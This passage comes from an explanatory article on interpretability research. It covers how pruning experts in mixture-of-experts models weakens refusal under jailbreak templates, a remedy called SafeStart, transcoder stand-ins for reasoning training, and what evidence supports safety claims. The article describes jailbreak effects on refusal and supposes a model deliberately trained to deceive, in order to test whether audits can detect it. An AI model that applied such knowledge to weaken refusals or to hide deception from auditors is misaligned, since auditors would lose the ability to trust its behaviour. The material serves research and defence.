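The researchers also found that most of the damage happened at the first token, where 92 of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that turned harmful under refusal suppression differed from the original model's. Removing experts had shifted the activations at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. Undoing this shift removed 97% of the increase that arose at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Random directions did not have this effect. An explanation found in a stand-in also needs to be confirmed in the original model. Making the same shift in the original models, with all their experts running, reproduced 100% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 75% in OLMoE.

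Their remedy, called SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. In other words, it leaves the likely carriers of refusal alone. To check it, they gave the models 889 new requests, having fixed the analysis before generating any answers. These are the changes in harmful answers under refusal suppression, in percentage points:

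| Model | Fewer experts, first 472 requests | With SafeStart | Fewer experts, 889 new requests | With SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had set a limit of 3 points for an acceptable rise. On the new requests, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE met it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had an estimated rise of 2.6 points but did not meet the limit, because its confidence interval reached 4.4. The remedy's effect also depends on the type of jailbreak. In Ling-lite, with a template that dictates the opening words of the answer, harmful answers rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it. A stand-in that passes with one template therefore needs testing with others.

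All this takes little compute by the standards of interpretability research. Generating and judging 1,416 answers (472 requests in three forms) takes minutes on one GPU.

### Judging a stand-in by the behaviour it should explain

Hu and colleagues built their transcoder adapters to explain what reasoning training changes in a model, so they tested whether the adapters reproduce the long answers and higher scores on hard problems that this training produces. In the first version of their paper, they report that the adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. If training had raised a score from 30% to 60%, a stand-in in this range would score between 45% and 57%. The fraction of accuracy gain recovered is easier to interpret than the fraction of loss recovered, because its baseline is a working model without the reasoning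 training.

A control run by Hu and colleagues helps to explain the shortfall. They took their comparison model, which had the base model's MLP layers and no transcoders, and fine-tuned those layers in the ordinary way on the same text, without requiring them to be sparse or readable. The result fell short of the reasoning model by about as much as the adapters did. The likely cause is the training text, which came from QwQ-32B, while the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from a different model's answers. When they removed this mismatch by building adapters for QwQ-32B itself, the accuracy nearly matched QwQ-32B's own.

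They then used the stand-in to trace hesitation, the habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering, to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Adding only these features to the model with base MLP layers brought the frequency back to 5.5 and restored about three-quarters of the length. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

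After these experiments on the stand-in, Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in the original reasoning model. Its answers also became shorter, and its accuracy dropped somewhat more than the stand-in's had. The intervention was crude, since they had to use half strength because full strength made the model incoherent. The result is still good evidence that these features affect answer length in the original, though other parts of the model may also contribute.

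The same design would work for refusal. A researcher could train adapters on the difference between a base model and its chat version, then measure what share of the added refusals the adapters recover. If the base model refuses 5% of harmful requests, the chat model 95% and the stand-in 80%, the share is $(80-5)/(95-5)$, or about 83%. The researcher would still need the prompt-by-prompt comparison to see which refusals are missing, and harmless prompts to check for extra refusals.

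### Matching the evidence to the claim

A stand-in can pass every test of output faithfulness and still not support the claim a researcher wants to make. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Even this does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks.

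*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims (2026)* argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims. When a claim is based on a stand-in, one of those assumptions is that the original model uses the same mechanism. Intervening on the stand-in can't test this, so the procedure ends with a test on the original.

A claim that a model lacks some behaviour needs a further check, because an audit of a stand-in can miss behaviour that the original has. Suppose an audit finds no sign of deception. The auditor could train a copy of the original to deceive in a specific way, build a stand-in from that copy by the same method, and repeat the audit. If the repeat audit misses the planted deception, the first result is very weak evidence that the original is not deceptive. If it finds the deception, the first result is somewhat more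 reassuring, though deception that arose naturally might be harder to find.

| Claim about the original | Evidence it needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | In the original's activations, the feature predicts the concept on new text better than random directions do. Retraining the dictionary finds it again. | Whether the original uses the feature |
| A feature causes the behaviour | Suppressing the feature in the original weakens the behaviour in free answers, and adding it strengthens the behaviour. Random directions have much less effect. | Whether other parts also cause the behaviour, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
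| The behaviour is absent | Varied tests of the original find no cases, with an upper limit from the rule of three. Any audit of a stand-in also finds the behaviour when someone has deliberately trained it in. | Rates below the limit, and prompts unlike those in the test |
| The model is safe | The claim names particular harms and uses. Tests cover the original as people will use it, including determined attacks. Each narrower claim in the argument has its own evidence. | New attacks and uses outside the stated ones. Results from a stand-in can contribute but are never enough alone. |
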